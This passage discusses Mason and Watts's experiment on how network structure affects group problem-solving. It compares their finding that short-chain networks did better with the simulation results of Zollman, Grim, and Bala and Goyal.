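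In Mason and Watts's experiment, networks with short chains between people did better, even though earlier theoretical work suggested that the landscape would favour networks that spread information more slowly. This is the opposite of what Zollman and Grim found in their simulations. Mason and Watts explain the difference by how people chose between exploring and copying, which depended partly on the network, whereas simulated agents follow the same rule in every network.

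The experiment tests Grim's model more closely than Bala and Goyal's. A given place always had the same score, so nobody could abandon the best one because of a run of bad luck. Every participant also had exactly three neighbours, so the experiment tested the effect of rearranging links but not of adding them, and in Bala and Goyal's royal family example the added links harm learning.
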